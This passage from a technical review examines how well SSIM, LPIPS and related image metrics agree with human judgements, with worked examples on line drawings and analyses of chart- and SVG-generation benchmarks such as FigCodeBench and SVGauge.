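| Super-resolution | 64.7 | 65.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| Video deblurring | 58.2 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| Colouring | 63.5 | 58.1 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Extra video frames | 55.0 | 57.7 | 63.2 | 68.6 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.1 | 69.8 | 73.9 |

SSIM does no better than squared error on these patches, although it was clearly better on the compressed photographs tested in 2004. LPIPS gains most on the traditional distortions, which include shifts and warps that SSIM was not designed to handle.

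The human figure is easy to misread. It is the expected score of a person who chooses each patch as often as the judges did. If a share p of the judges chose one patch, this person scores

p² + (1 − p)²

For a vote of four to one, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A formula that always picked the majority's favourite would score 0.80 on the same triplet. The human average of 73.9% is therefore not the maximum, and with five votes per triplet, it implies that a perfect predictor of the majority would score between 78% and 84%. Even so, researchers often treat the human figure as a ceiling. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses 83% as the ceiling for the traditional and network distortions.

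The formula also counts each judge as agreeing with their own vote. Without these self-matches, two different judges agree on only about 67% of the triplets. LPIPS scores 69.8%, so it predicts a judge's choice slightly better than another judge does. Many of the triplets are close calls, which makes 70% a better score than it sounds.

LPIPS has an advantage in the first two rows because its weights were fitted to the same kinds of distortion. The four sets of real outputs are a fairer test. On these, SSIM averages 59.8%, LPIPS 65.3% and humans 69.5%. Weighting AlexNet's features equally, without using any human judgements, gives 65.0%, so nearly all of LPIPS's advantage over SSIM comes from features the network learned for recognising objects.

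Networks can learn such features without labels. A network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs averaged 68.1% over all six sets, close to AlexNet's 68.9% with equal weights. A network with random filters averaged only 64.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world. Chang Ortega and colleagues examined this by varying only the training goal, from naming objects to modelling what images look like. Training on a mixture of the two goals gave the best match to people on BAPPS and in their five other comparisons.

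When Zhang and colleagues used the human data more heavily, by letting training change all of AlexNet's filters, the score on the traditional and network distortions rose from 76.8% to 80.6%, but the score on real outputs fell from 65.0% to 64.3%. The network had adapted to the distortions it was trained on. Since the training on 300,000 judgements of photographic patches didn't carry over fully to other photographic patches, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to bar charts.

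### What the judges never saw

The BAPPS judges saw only small patches of images. A chart of 1000 by 600 pixels has room for about 146 of these patches. Many would be blank, and others would contain part of a label or a short piece of a line. A judge could not tell from one patch whether the legend matches the curves or whether the axis starts at zero.

Zhang and colleagues chose small patches because whole images vary too much for any dataset to cover a reasonable share of them, and because small patches draw attention to low-level similarity instead of the meaning of the scene. They also point out that similarity has many senses. In a scatter plot, for example, whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle depends on whether colour or shape encodes the variable of interest. Using patches keeps such questions out of the data, and therefore out of the weights that LPIPS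 learned from it.

The material is also narrow, because all the patches come from photographs or video frames. Some may contain a street sign or a plain wall, but BAPPS has no category for text, line drawings or large areas of a single flat colour. Nobody tested whether a judge minds when a 3 turns into an 8, which would be a serious error in a chart but would hardly stand out in a patch of a street scene.

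Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, argue that recognition training teaches the backbone network to ignore many differences, and that nobody knows exactly which ones. A dog's label doesn't change when it stands further to the left or has a different coat, so a network trained to name dogs may discard some information about position and texture. That loss matters in a scatter plot, where the positions of the points are the data. Seidler et al. also suspect that LPIPS responds more to semantic similarity, meaning similar content, than to the subtle visible changes it is supposed to measure. This wouldn't help with scoring charts, because the content it responds to is what distinguishes ImageNet's categories, and those don't depend on the height of a bar.

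*FoMo* (Lew, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out another limitation of forced choices. Each choice records which of two pictures is closer to one reference, but not whether one pair is more alike than another pair with a different reference. A benchmark that averages LPIPS over a hundred charts assumes that a distance of 0.2 means the same for a scatter plot as for a pie chart, but nothing in the training data ensures this.

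For photographs, Lew and colleagues found that the assumption holds fairly well. They added noise to a photograph and had an image generator restore it. The more noise they added, the less the result resembled the original. They showed 28 people two pairs, each an original and its restored version, made from different photographs, and asked which pair was more alike. The answers matched the order of the noise levels 90% of the time, but only 64% of the time when the levels were nearly equal. Over 20,000 pairs, the noise level had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with LPIPS using AlexNet and 0.92 using VGG. These pairs ranged from barely altered to almost entirely redrawn, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

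### Pairs on which LPIPS and people part completely

LPIPS makes some extreme errors that its averages on BAPPS don't show. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, used a computer search to find two kinds of pictures that LPIPS scores wrongly. Some look completely different from the original photograph but have an LPIPS distance as small as that of a slightly noisy copy. Others look almost the same as the original but have a larger LPIPS distance than an unrelated photograph. With the VGG backbone, the distance in these nearly identical pairs averaged 3.1 times the typical distance between two different photographs in the test.

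Kettunen and colleagues proposed averaging as a remedy. Their metric, E-LPIPS, applies the same random change to both pictures, such as a small shift, a mirror image, a swap of colour channels, a change in brightness or a reduction in size. It averages the distance over many such changes, at least 300 for a precise value. A picture that fools the network at one position and size is unlikely to fool it under all the other changes. They also included more of the network's layers and made minor changes to the network itself. In the nearly identical pairs, the largest distance the search could produce fell from 3.1 to 0.63 times the typical distance between different photographs.

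Kettunen and colleagues measured E-LPIPS at 69.2% on BAPPS, between ordinary LPIPS with VGG (68.7%) and with SqueezeNet (70.1%). Ordinary LPIPS has much larger blind spots than E-LPIPS but scores nearly the same, so a good BAPPS score doesn't rule out gross errors on unusual images. However, the researchers searched for these image pairs, and a plotting script is unlikely to produce one by accident. They also collected no ratings of the pairs, instead using squared pixel error as a stand-in for visible difference and printing examples for readers to judge.

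### New tests in 2026

Newer studies confirm that LPIPS beats SSIM on BAPPS. Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026), in *A new Image Similarity Metric*, compared metric scores with the share of judges who called two patches the same. The Spearman correlation was 0.633 for LPIPS, 0.390 for PSNR and 0.365 for SSIM. DISTS, a later metric that compares texture and structure in network features separately, reached 0.649. Di Marino and colleagues' own metric, which compares textures and colours without a neural network, reached 0.537. They accept that the network metrics are more accurate, but object that these give a score without showing which parts of the picture caused it.

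In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) tested 17 existing metrics and one of their own on whole photographs. Bovik co-invented SSIM. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings for four of the metrics. CSIQ and KADID-10k, like LIVE and TID2013, contain photographs with artificial damage. PIPAL also includes the output of neural networks that restore damaged pictures.

| Collection | SSIM | MS-SSIM | LPIPS (VGG) | LPIPS (AlexNet) |
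|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.923 |
| CSIQ | 0.837 | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.923 |
| TID2013 | 0.627 | 0.786 | 0.670 | 0.744 |
| KADID-10k | 0.621 | 0.826 | 0.724 | 0.824 |
| PIPAL (validation set) | 0.363 | 0.491 | 0.612 | 0.620 |

LPIPS beats plain SSIM in every row, but the 2003 multi-scale version of SSIM matches or beats LPIPS on three of the four collections with artificial damage. LPIPS has its clear advantage on PIPAL, where restoration networks add plausible detail that doesn't line up with the original pixel by pixel. The choice of backbone matters more here than on BAPPS. On KADID-10k, AlexNet and VGG differ by 0.10.

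Image size also affects how well LPIPS agrees with human ratings. Saini and colleagues resized the TID2013 pictures so that the shorter side was 256 or 512 pixels, and compared the scores at each size with the same human ratings. At the larger size, the correlation for LPIPS fell from 0.824 to 0.697 with AlexNet and from 0.757 to 0.661 with VGG. SSIM fell from 0.727 to 0.641, while PSNR stayed at about 0.71. A paper that reports LPIPS should therefore state the image size used for scoring, as well as the backbone and version.

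Averages over a collection include many easy comparisons, such as a lightly damaged copy against a heavily damaged one. To find harder ones, Saini and colleagues selected 24,623 pairs of damaged copies whose PSNR differed by less than a quarter of a decibel. PSNR agreed with the human ratings in 49% of these pairs, no better than chance. LPIPS with VGG agreed in 65% and DISTS in 74%.

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) extends the comparison beyond damaged photographs, using forced choices between the outputs of programs that edit pictures, combine them, show a scene from a new angle or turn a picture into a 3D model. LPIPS scored 97% on the new angles, 69% on the combined pictures, 66% on the 3D models and 62% on the edits. Its overall score was 69.5%, against 72.9% for DreamSim, a metric fitted to human choices about whole images. The results vary so much between tasks that the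 score for new angles is a poor guide to how LPIPS would do on 3D models.

Saini and colleagues also ran a small study of cases where metrics disagree. Their metric, JLD (Jacobian Lens Distance), takes features from an early layer of an image network and keeps only the directions that most affect the network's final output. They used human ratings to choose a few settings, but not to fit those directions. On the network distortions in BAPPS, JLD matched 82.1% of human choices, compared with 82.4% for LPIPS with AlexNet. It did worse on the traditional distortions, matching 68.1%, compared with 71.4% for LPIPS with VGG.

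Ten people each completed 40 trials, picking the picture closer to a reference or answering that they couldn't tell. Leaving out trials without a clear majority, JLD matched the majority's choice in 24 of 28 trials and DISTS in 14 of 26. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlapping, at roughly 67% to 96% for JLD and 33% to 73% for DISTS. In the 16 trials that used pictures with already published ratings, JLD was right 12 times and DISTS 4 times. If the two metrics were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Saini and colleagues list the small number of participants among the study's limitations. They chose the trials because metrics disagreed on them, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary pictures. They also didn't report how often LPIPS matched the majority's choice.

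## Why can a one-pixel shift cost more than a missing line?

Charts and diagrams are largely thin marks on an empty background. SSIM compares windows at the same position in both pictures, so a thin line that moves by one pixel no longer overlaps its counterpart. The empty windows around it still match perfectly. A picture of a single line shows both effects, and a reader can check the numbers by hand.

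### One black line on a white canvas

The reference image is a white canvas 800 pixels wide, with one black vertical line one pixel wide, well away from the edges. One generated image leaves the line out, and another has it one pixel too far to the right. SSIM uses an unweighted 8 by 8 window that moves one pixel at a time, which gives 793 horizontal positions. All rows are the same, so the canvas's height doesn't matter.

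A window that contains the line has one black column (level 0) and seven white ones (level 255). Its mean is 255 · 7/8 = 223.1, and its variance is 255² · 1/8 · 7/8 = 7,112. If both pictures have a line in the window but in different columns, each line faces white in the other picture. The black columns are 223.1 below the mean and the white ones 31.9 above it, so the covariance is

σ₁₂ = [2 · (−223.1 · 31.9) + 6 · 31.9²] / 8 ≈ −1,016

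The table gives the values for the three kinds of window, with the reference first.

| Window | Means | Variances | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line in either picture | 255 and 255 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Line in the reference only | 223.1 and 255 | 7,112 and 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Line in both, one pixel apart | 223.1 and 223.1 | 7,112 and 7,112 | −1,016 | −0.138 |

When the line is missing, the luminance factor is 0.991, but the rest of the formula is 58.5 / (7,112 + 58.5) = 0.008. When the line has moved, the means are equal, so the luminance factor is 1, and the rest of the formula is (−2,032 + 58.5) / (14,224 + 58.5) = −0.138.

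Leaving the line out affects 8 of the 793 windows. Moving it affects 9, because 7 windows contain both lines and 2 contain only one of them:

Line missing: (785 · 1 + 8 · 0.008) / 793 ≈ 0.990

Line shifted: (784 · 1 + 7 · (−0.138) + 2 · 0.008) / 793 ≈ 0.987

The blank canvas, where the line is missing, scores higher than the picture with the line shifted by one pixel. PSNR ranks them the same way, at 29.0 decibels for the missing line and 26.0 for the shifted one, because a missing line makes one column wrong and a shifted line makes two columns wrong.

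### Position errors cost too much

If the line moves by 8 pixels or more, no window contains both lines. Sixteen windows then score 0.008, and the average falls to 0.980. This loss is exactly twice that from leaving the line out, because SSIM penalizes both the missing line and the added one. A shift of 400 pixels lowers the score no more than a shift of 8, and a shift of one pixel already causes 63% of this maximum loss. A one-pixel shift would hardly matter to a reader, but a 400-pixel shift could put a marker for 2010 at 2020.

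A line shifted by one pixel scores lower than a missing line in square windows of every width and in the original Gaussian window. In a square window K pixels wide, the shifted line scores about −1/(K − 1) as long as K is small. In the Gaussian window, the central columns carry more weight, so the score falls to −0.31 in the windows closest to the lines. Averaged over the canvas, the missing line scores 0.988 and the shifted one 0.985.

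The score also depends on the step between windows and on how close a line is to the edge of the picture. If the window moves four pixels at a time, as in FFmpeg, the same one-pixel shift scores 0.989 at three out of four line positions and 0.984 at the fourth. *Understanding SSIM* notes that the original program drops a five-pixel border from the map of scores, and *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on comparing scientific data, warns that this can reduce the emphasis on pixels near the edges. In the example, a line in the very first column falls in only one window, so leaving it out lowers the score by an eighth as much as leaving out a line in the middle. A frame drawn along the edge of a figure therefore counts for less than a grid line inside it.

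When both pictures are shrunk to half size, the shift's score depends on whether the line started in an odd or an even column. If the line's old and new columns fall in the same block of two by two pixels, the small pictures are identical and the shift scores 1. If they fall in neighbouring blocks, it scores 0.975, below the 0.980 for the missing line.

### Empty background raises every score

The other problem is that both scores are so high. A blank canvas has nothing in common with the reference except its background, and it scores 0.990. If a share b of the windows is blank in both pictures, and the remaining windows average s, the overall score is

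SSIM = b + (1 − b) · s

With 95% of the windows blank, an image whose content scores 0.2 gets 0.96 overall, and one whose content scores −0.2 gets 0.94. A difference of 0.02 can therefore separate a partial match from no match. Adding white margins raises the score without improving the content. On a canvas 1,600 pixels wide, the image with the missing line scores 0.995 instead of 0.990. White margins help explain why a blank white image scored 0.909 against a real diagram in *Back2Struct* (2026).

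Blank space also dilutes LPIPS, which averages distances over the positions in each layer. Blank regions contribute a distance of about 0, so a chart with wide margins gets a lower distance than the same chart without them.

In *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking*, Rubinstein, Donaty and Engel (2026) rendered 100 views of a detailed 3D model in Blender, rebuilt the model from those views with photogrammetry software, and rendered the rebuilt version from the same camera positions. A solid-colour background filled much of each frame, so ordinary SSIM tended to give high scores even to poor reconstructions.

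Rubinstein and colleagues addressed this by giving a weight of 0 to every pixel that had the exact background colour in both pictures and a weight of 1 to all others, then averaging the SSIM map with these weights. If an object fills 20% of the frame and SSIM averages 0.5 over its pixels, ordinary SSIM is about 0.9 and the weighted version is 0.5. These figures are only an illustration, since the paper doesn't report unweighted scores.

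SSIM has no way to give the main subject more weight, even in photographs without a solid background. In *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*, Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025) damaged either the foreground or the background of about 500 photographs. The PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores depended mainly on the size of the damaged area and hardly on whether it was in the foreground or the background. In a chart, the title and the data may cover similar areas, but an error in the data is usually worse.

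### Small shifts can reverse LPIPS's choices

LPIPS compares features that summarise larger patches of the picture, so we might expect it to tolerate a small shift. Ghildyal and Liu (2022) tested this in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, using BAPPS, the dataset of human similarity judgments behind LPIPS. They moved both distorted versions in each item sideways by one, two or three pixels, left the reference in place, and cropped all the images to the same size. Then they counted how often the shift changed which version a metric rated closer to the reference.

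The table shows these reversals as percentages, for pictures 256 pixels wide, together with each metric's agreement with human choices on the unshifted pictures.

| Metric | Agreement | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 61.4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| MS-SSIM | 62.5 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| E-LPIPS | 68.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet), as published | 68.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
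| LPIPS (AlexNet), retrained | 70.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS (AlexNet) | 70.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

At one pixel, LPIPS is about as unstable as SSIM, but LPIPS gets only slightly worse as the shift grows. E-LPIPS does no better, because it applies the same random changes to both images, so a shift between them remains. On images reduced to 64 pixels, where one pixel is a larger part of the image, a one-pixel shift reversed 13.1% of SSIM's rankings and 6.8% of LPIPS's.

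These rates probably understate the problem for a benchmark. This test shifts both candidates together, so much of the penalty cancels out. If only one of two models draws its chart a pixel too far to the right, that model takes the full penalty.

Two properties of the network cause the reversals. First, when one picture shifts, its responses shift with it, so LPIPS subtracts responses that belong to different parts of the picture. Second, AlexNet's first layer applies its filters only every four pixels, and later layers space the responses further apart. Detail finer than this spacing can appear or disappear when the picture shifts, an effect called aliasing.

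A row of eight responses shows how this works. Suppose that one filter responds at a single position:

0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0

Suppose a row of values has an 8 in the fourth position and zeros elsewhere. A layer that keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh values outputs 0, 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the 8 moves to the fifth position and the layer outputs 0, 0, 8, 0. The squared difference between the two outputs is 64.

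Ghildyal and Liu's main change was to blur the responses with an existing method, BlurPool, before thinning them out. In the example, replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour gives 0, 2, 2, 0 before the shift and 0, 0, 4, 0 after it, so the squared difference falls to 8. They also made AlexNet's first layer apply its filters at every pixel, and retrained the metric on unshifted BAPPS pictures. Reversals under a one-pixel shift fell from 2.9% to 0.6%, while agreement with people fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

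The ablation tests in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* show that BlurPool also helps with networks other than AlexNet. Adding it cut reversals at one pixel from 3.0% to 0.7% in the VGG version and from 7.4% to 2.0% in the SqueezeNet version. A learned blur that adapts to the content of the image worked less well than the fixed one. The tests used only photographs and video frames, with shifts of at most three pixels, so they don't show what happens when a browser moves a paragraph by forty.

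### When is a shift invisible?

Ghildyal and Liu call these shifts imperceptible, but their experiment supports that only for the smallest. They showed people two 256-pixel-wide crops of the same photograph side by side and asked whether the crops were the same. The participants knew that one might have moved. After excluding two people who failed a check, Ghildyal and Liu had 150 answers for each size of shift.

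| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "same" (%) | 93.3 | 80.7 | 56.0 | 34.7 | 26.7 | 10.0 |

Most people missed a one-pixel shift, but about two thirds noticed a three-pixel shift. People can also notice a shift without caring about it. In an example with two distorted frames, a one-pixel shift didn't change which frame any viewer judged closer to the reference, but it reversed the MS-SSIM and LPIPS rankings.

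In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) compared how sensitive people and metrics are to shifts. They used existing human ratings to put all the metrics on a common scale and measured the point on that scale where people start to notice a distortion. They then calculated how large a shift each metric needed to reach that point. SSIM reached it at about 0.03 degrees of visual angle and LPIPS at 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the images. People needed 0.23 degrees to notice a shift in natural photographs.

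Small displacements may be easier to see in line drawings than in photographs. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues cite older experiments in which people detected displacements of 0.024 degrees in simple artificial patterns. They attribute this to hyperacuity, the eye's ability to detect very small misalignments. On a 96-pixel-per-inch desktop monitor seen from 60 centimetres, 0.23 degrees is about nine pixels and 0.024 degrees about one. A reader may therefore see at once that a bar stops one pixel short of a grid line, even if the same displacement would be invisible in a photograph of a forest. SSIM's sensitivity to displacement is defensible for such marks, but it is wrong to penalise a displaced mark more than a missing one, as SSIM does.

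### A developer who refused to interpret SSIM

In his undergraduate dissertation, *sketch2code*, Robinson (2018) had to decide what to do with SSIM scores he didn't trust. He compared two programs that turn a paper sketch of a web page into working code, one using hand-designed image processing and the other a neural network. He ran both on 250 sketches and compared the resulting pages with the originals, from which he had removed colours, fonts and other styling.

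Robinson reported SSIM and squared error to allow comparison with earlier work on this task. But he declined to interpret the scores because small differences in structure that a person would consider harmless can greatly distort them. Web pages are especially prone to this. If a heading wraps onto a second line, everything below it moves down, and each paragraph is then compared with the wrong part of the reference.

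The neural network had higher SSIM scores than the other program (p = 0.001), which agrees with Robinson's other measures. All 22 web designers and developers who compared the pages also preferred its results overall. But the difference in SSIM was small. Robinson's effect size of 0.156 means that a randomly chosen page from the neural network would score higher than one from the other program about 58% of the time. For the number of edits needed to correct the page's structure, the effect size was 0.818, which means the neural network's page would do better about 91% of the time.

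This is weak support for SSIM, since a random ranking of two programs has an even chance of being right. Robinson's refusal also leaves open whether the small difference in SSIM reflects harmless shifts or real similarities between the two programs' pages. Aligning the pages before scoring them would have helped answer that.

### Five remedies, tested on the line

Each remedy below changes either the image or the averaging that produces the score. The cropped and blurred versions use the 8 by 8 window, and the masked and multi-scale versions use the Gaussian window.

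| Method | Line missing | Line shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None (8 by 8 window) | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Crop to 100 columns around the line | 0.915 | 0.893 |
| Mask the shared background | 0.004 | −0.308 |
| Align first | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Blur over five columns | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.963 | 0.945 to 0.999 |

Cropping and masking spread the scores out but leave them in the wrong order, because they address the background and not position. Cropping also hides anything outside the crop, such as a stray label in the margin. If a program crops each picture to its own content and then enlarges both to the same size, a drawing in the corner of the page can match one that fills it. Back2Struct avoids white padding by resizing every drawing to a square, which can hide wrong proportions.

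A mask must exclude only the pixels that are background in both images, as in Rubinstein and colleagues' method. A mask based on the reference alone would hide an extra curve drawn across an empty area. Even a mask based on both can remove real content, such as the white parts of an object on a white background. It also requires an exact colour match, so it does nothing if one background is off by a single grey level.

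Aligning the images before scoring removes the penalty for a shifted line, but it also removes the penalty for every other uniform displacement. Rubinstein and colleagues matched the position, rotation and size of their rebuilt objects before scoring them. That is reasonable for photogrammetry, because photographs alone don't reveal how large an object is, but in a floor plan drawn to scale, the wrong size is an error. Alignment is also seldom perfect. *MS-GS* (2025), a method for rebuilding scenes from a few photographs, still had small camera errors after alignment, and in its tests PSNR and SSIM dropped steeply at offsets of a few pixels.

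Blurring both images before comparing them makes a shifted line score better than a missing one, because the widened lines overlap, but it also removes detail. A decimal point two pixels wide and two high, blurred over a five by five square, is at most 16% of the way from white to black, so 1.5 and 15 become harder to tell apart. Blurring also makes a finely dashed black line almost the same as a solid grey one.

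Scoring at several scales has a similar effect, but less reliably. Peterka and colleagues warn that MS-SSIM doesn't account for shifts, and in the example its score depends on where the line is. If the line's original and shifted columns fall in the same block at the first halving, the shifted image scores 0.999. If the line crosses the exact middle of the canvas, the two columns stay separate at all five sizes and the score is 0.945, below that of the missing line. MS-SSIM also gives the full-size picture little weight, which hides errors in small labels.

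Another variant, CW-SSIM, compares wavelet coefficients, which describe local patterns at different sizes, and is meant to tolerate small shifts and rotations. In Ghildyal and Liu's test it was no steadier than SSIM at one pixel, with 3.9% reversals, but it was steadier at three. *Understanding SSIM* objects to the aim of tolerating shifts, since a game designer usually wants the geometry exactly where they put it. In charts, too, moving a data point five pixels against its axis changes its value, and moving a label can attach it to the wrong bar, though moving the whole plot five pixels to the right does neither.

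Distinguishing these cases takes two scores, one that tolerates small shifts and one that measures them. *Elastic3D* (2025), a method for turning ordinary video into stereo video, scores appearance by searching along the same row for the best-matching patch, and reports position error separately. The appearance score stays fairly high for shifts of up to about 13 pixels. For a chart, an evaluator could first remove the shift of the whole plot, then measure how far each label and data point is from its correct place relative to the axes. The search range would need to be smaller than the gap between neighbouring marks. If bars are 10 pixels apart, a 13-pixel search could match a label to the wrong bar.

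## Do the scores agree with human ratings of charts, figures and vector graphics?

Studies of charts, figures and vector graphics seem to disagree about how well SSIM and LPIPS match human ratings. When studies compare models by their average scores, both metrics often correlate with ratings at 0.7 or more, ignoring the minus sign for LPIPS. For individual pictures, one study found a correlation of 0.70 for SSIM, while another found only −0.14 for LPIPS. The studies also differ in who rated the pictures and what the raters judged.

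### Twenty-four models in four languages

The largest comparison comes from FigCodeBench, where 24 models write code to reproduce scientific figures. Chen and colleagues compared each model's average SSIM and LPIPS with its average grade from a panel of three model judges. They report Spearman correlations of 0.79 for SSIM and −0.74 for LPIPS in Python, and 0.55 and −0.63 in LaTeX. LPIPS correlates more strongly than SSIM with the panel's grades in Matlab, R and LaTeX, but not in Python.

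Failed scripts lower both the image scores and the judges' grades, which may raise these correlations. A model's completion rate, the share of its scripts that ran, can by itself predict much of the judges' ranking, even though it doesn't measure how the pictures look.

The published columns in the table give the correlations with the panel that Chen and colleagues reported. The other columns are recalculated from the 24 model averages in the same paper.

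| Language | SSIM, published | SSIM, recalculated | LPIPS, published | LPIPS, recalculated | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.79 | 0.84 | −0.74 | −0.75 | 0.81 |
| Matlab | 0.76 | 0.87 | −0.89 | −0.95 | 0.79 |
| R | 0.72 | 0.88 | −0.74 | −0.82 | 0.91 |
| LaTeX | 0.55 | 0.91 | −0.63 | −0.94 | 0.89 |

In R, the completion rate predicts the judges' ranking better than either image score. In Python and LaTeX, it does nearly as well as the better image score. An image score does much better than the completion rate only in Matlab, with −0.95 for LPIPS against 0.79 for the completion rate.

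The published correlations don't match the published averages, and the gap is large in LaTeX. The correlations may come from an earlier version of the scores. At least one of them must be wrong, because the paper gives a Spearman correlation of −0.53 and a Kendall correlation of −0.71 for a colour-difference formula in Matlab. With 24 models, a Kendall correlation that strong requires a Spearman correlation of −0.67 or stronger. These problems cast doubt on the apparent weakness of both metrics in LaTeX and on LPIPS's lead in R.

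In five cases, two models have exactly the same completion rate in the same language, so their scores can be compared without the effect of failures. LPIPS ranks four of these pairs in the same order as the judges and ties on the fifth. SSIM agrees with the judges on two and disagrees on three, though in two of those three the SSIM scores differ by 0.005 or less. The clearest case is in Matlab, where Grok 4.3 and GLM-4.6V both completed 83.8% of the tasks. The judges gave Grok 62 points out of 100 and GLM 31. Grok also has the better LPIPS score, at 0.605 against 0.753, but GLM has the better SSIM score, at 0.470 against 0.381. Five pairs are too few to establish a difference between the metrics, but they suggest that LPIPS reflects something about the pictures themselves.

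### From the judges to people

Chen and colleagues compared the image scores only with the panel's grades, so the link to human opinion is indirect. To test the panel, they asked 12 experts to grade 1,000 generated figures beside their references. Each expert had more than three years of experience with the programming languages and with scientific diagrams. The panel's total grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the experts' grades. The experts agreed fairly well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77).

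Experts and judges both scored chart type, layout, text, data and style, each worth 20 points. A figure that is correct except for its data can therefore still score 80. The panel also agreed less with the experts about data (0.78) than about chart type (0.88).

A metric that agrees with the panel doesn't necessarily agree with people to the same extent. If r₁ is the metric's correlation with the panel and r₂ is the panel's correlation with people, the metric's correlation with people can lie anywhere between

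r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)] and r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

The published correlations are 0.79 between SSIM and the panel in Python, and 0.83 between the panel and people. The correlation between SSIM and people could therefore be anywhere from 0.31 to almost 1. In LaTeX, where the published correlation between SSIM and the panel is 0.55, the range is from about 0 to 0.92. If the panel captures everything that SSIM and people have in common, the correlation is the product of the two, which is 0.66 in Python and 0.46 in LaTeX. Even the ranges are optimistic, because they hold only if both correlations describe the same pictures, and the first is a rank correlation over whole models while the second is a Pearson correlation over single figures.

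### How LPIPS misranks Claude Opus 4.7

In Python, Claude Opus 4.7 has an LPIPS distance of 0.726 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older open model, has 0.670, so by LPIPS the Qwen model's figures are closer to the references. The judges scored Opus higher, at about 76 points to Qwen's 43 or so. Opus also has the higher SSIM, at 0.583 compared with 0.506 for Qwen.

Crashes can't explain the reversal, because more than 99% of the Opus scripts ran, while a fifth of Qwen's failed. The same reversal occurs in R and LaTeX. Chen and colleagues suggest that Opus writes cautious code that runs reliably but produces generic charts without the reference's finer styling. These style differences may affect LPIPS more than the judges' ratings, because style is only one of the judges' five criteria.

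The paper also misreports the panel's average for Opus as 76.19, when the three judges' scores of 86.33, 77.59 and 73.56 average 79.16. The correct figure moves Opus from sixth place to third in the judges' ranking, while LPIPS ranks it 19th of 24. The correction weakens the recalculated correlation for LPIPS in Python from −0.75 to −0.71. Leaving Opus out strengthens it to −0.83, almost level with SSIM's 0.84, so this one model accounts for nearly all of LPIPS's disadvantage in Python.

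The image scores can also rank models of similar quality differently from the judges. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode. In Python, reasoning raised the judges' average from 76.8 to 78.5, but both image scores got slightly worse, with SSIM falling from 0.619 to 0.608 and LPIPS rising from 0.445 to 0.459. The completion rate also fell by about one percentage point, which may account for part of the change in the image scores.

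### Vector graphics: good for models, poor for pictures

Zini, Frigieri and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of vector graphics for *SVGauge*. They started with 333 SVG images from the web, ranging from plain black icons to elaborate illustrations. A captioning model wrote a prompt for each image, people checked the prompts, and eight language models wrote SVG code for every prompt. Forty people, some AI researchers and some without expertise, gave 2,461 ratings of how closely the graphics related to their prompts, from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (completely related).

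The table gives Spearman correlations with these ratings.

| Measure | Averages of eight models | Individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | −0.76 | −0.14 |
| DINO similarity | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| CLIPScore | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| SVGauge | 0.91 | 0.48 |

DINO similarity compares embeddings of the generated picture and the reference. CLIPScore compares the picture with the prompt and ignores the reference. SVGauge, Zini and colleagues' own metric, combines an embedding similarity with a comparison between the prompt and a caption that another model writes for the generated picture. Zini and colleagues chose SVGauge's settings on 2,000 of the ratings and kept the other 461 for testing, so it had an advantage over measures that nobody had adapted to icons.

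LPIPS ranks the models about as well as DINO similarity does, but it's far worse at ranking individual pictures. Its correlation with human ratings across models is imprecise because there are only eight models. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.95 to −0.12.

Three features of the study make LPIPS look worse on individual pictures than it would in a test of likeness. The most important is that people rated how well a picture fitted the prompt, whereas LPIPS measures how closely it resembles one reference image. If the prompt asks for a red apple, a good drawing of one from a different angle than the reference deserves a 5 from the raters but may have a large LPIPS distance. CLIPScore and SVGauge both use the prompt, so they measure something closer to what the raters judged.

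The ratings are also noisy, because 2,461 ratings across 333 prompts and eight models amount to roughly one person's opinion per picture. If two people's ratings of the same picture correlate at 0.5, a metric that perfectly predicted the average opinion would correlate with single ratings at only √0.5, or about 0.71. This limit applies to all four measures, so it doesn't explain why LPIPS trails the others.

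Blank images are the third complication. Zini and colleagues excluded code with syntax errors but kept valid code that produced an entirely white image. Such images made up 65% of the outputs from Gemma 2 9B and 22% from DeepSeek-R1 8B, but at most about 6% from each of the other six models. They always received the lowest human score. LPIPS may rate them less harshly, because a blank canvas matches an icon's white background.

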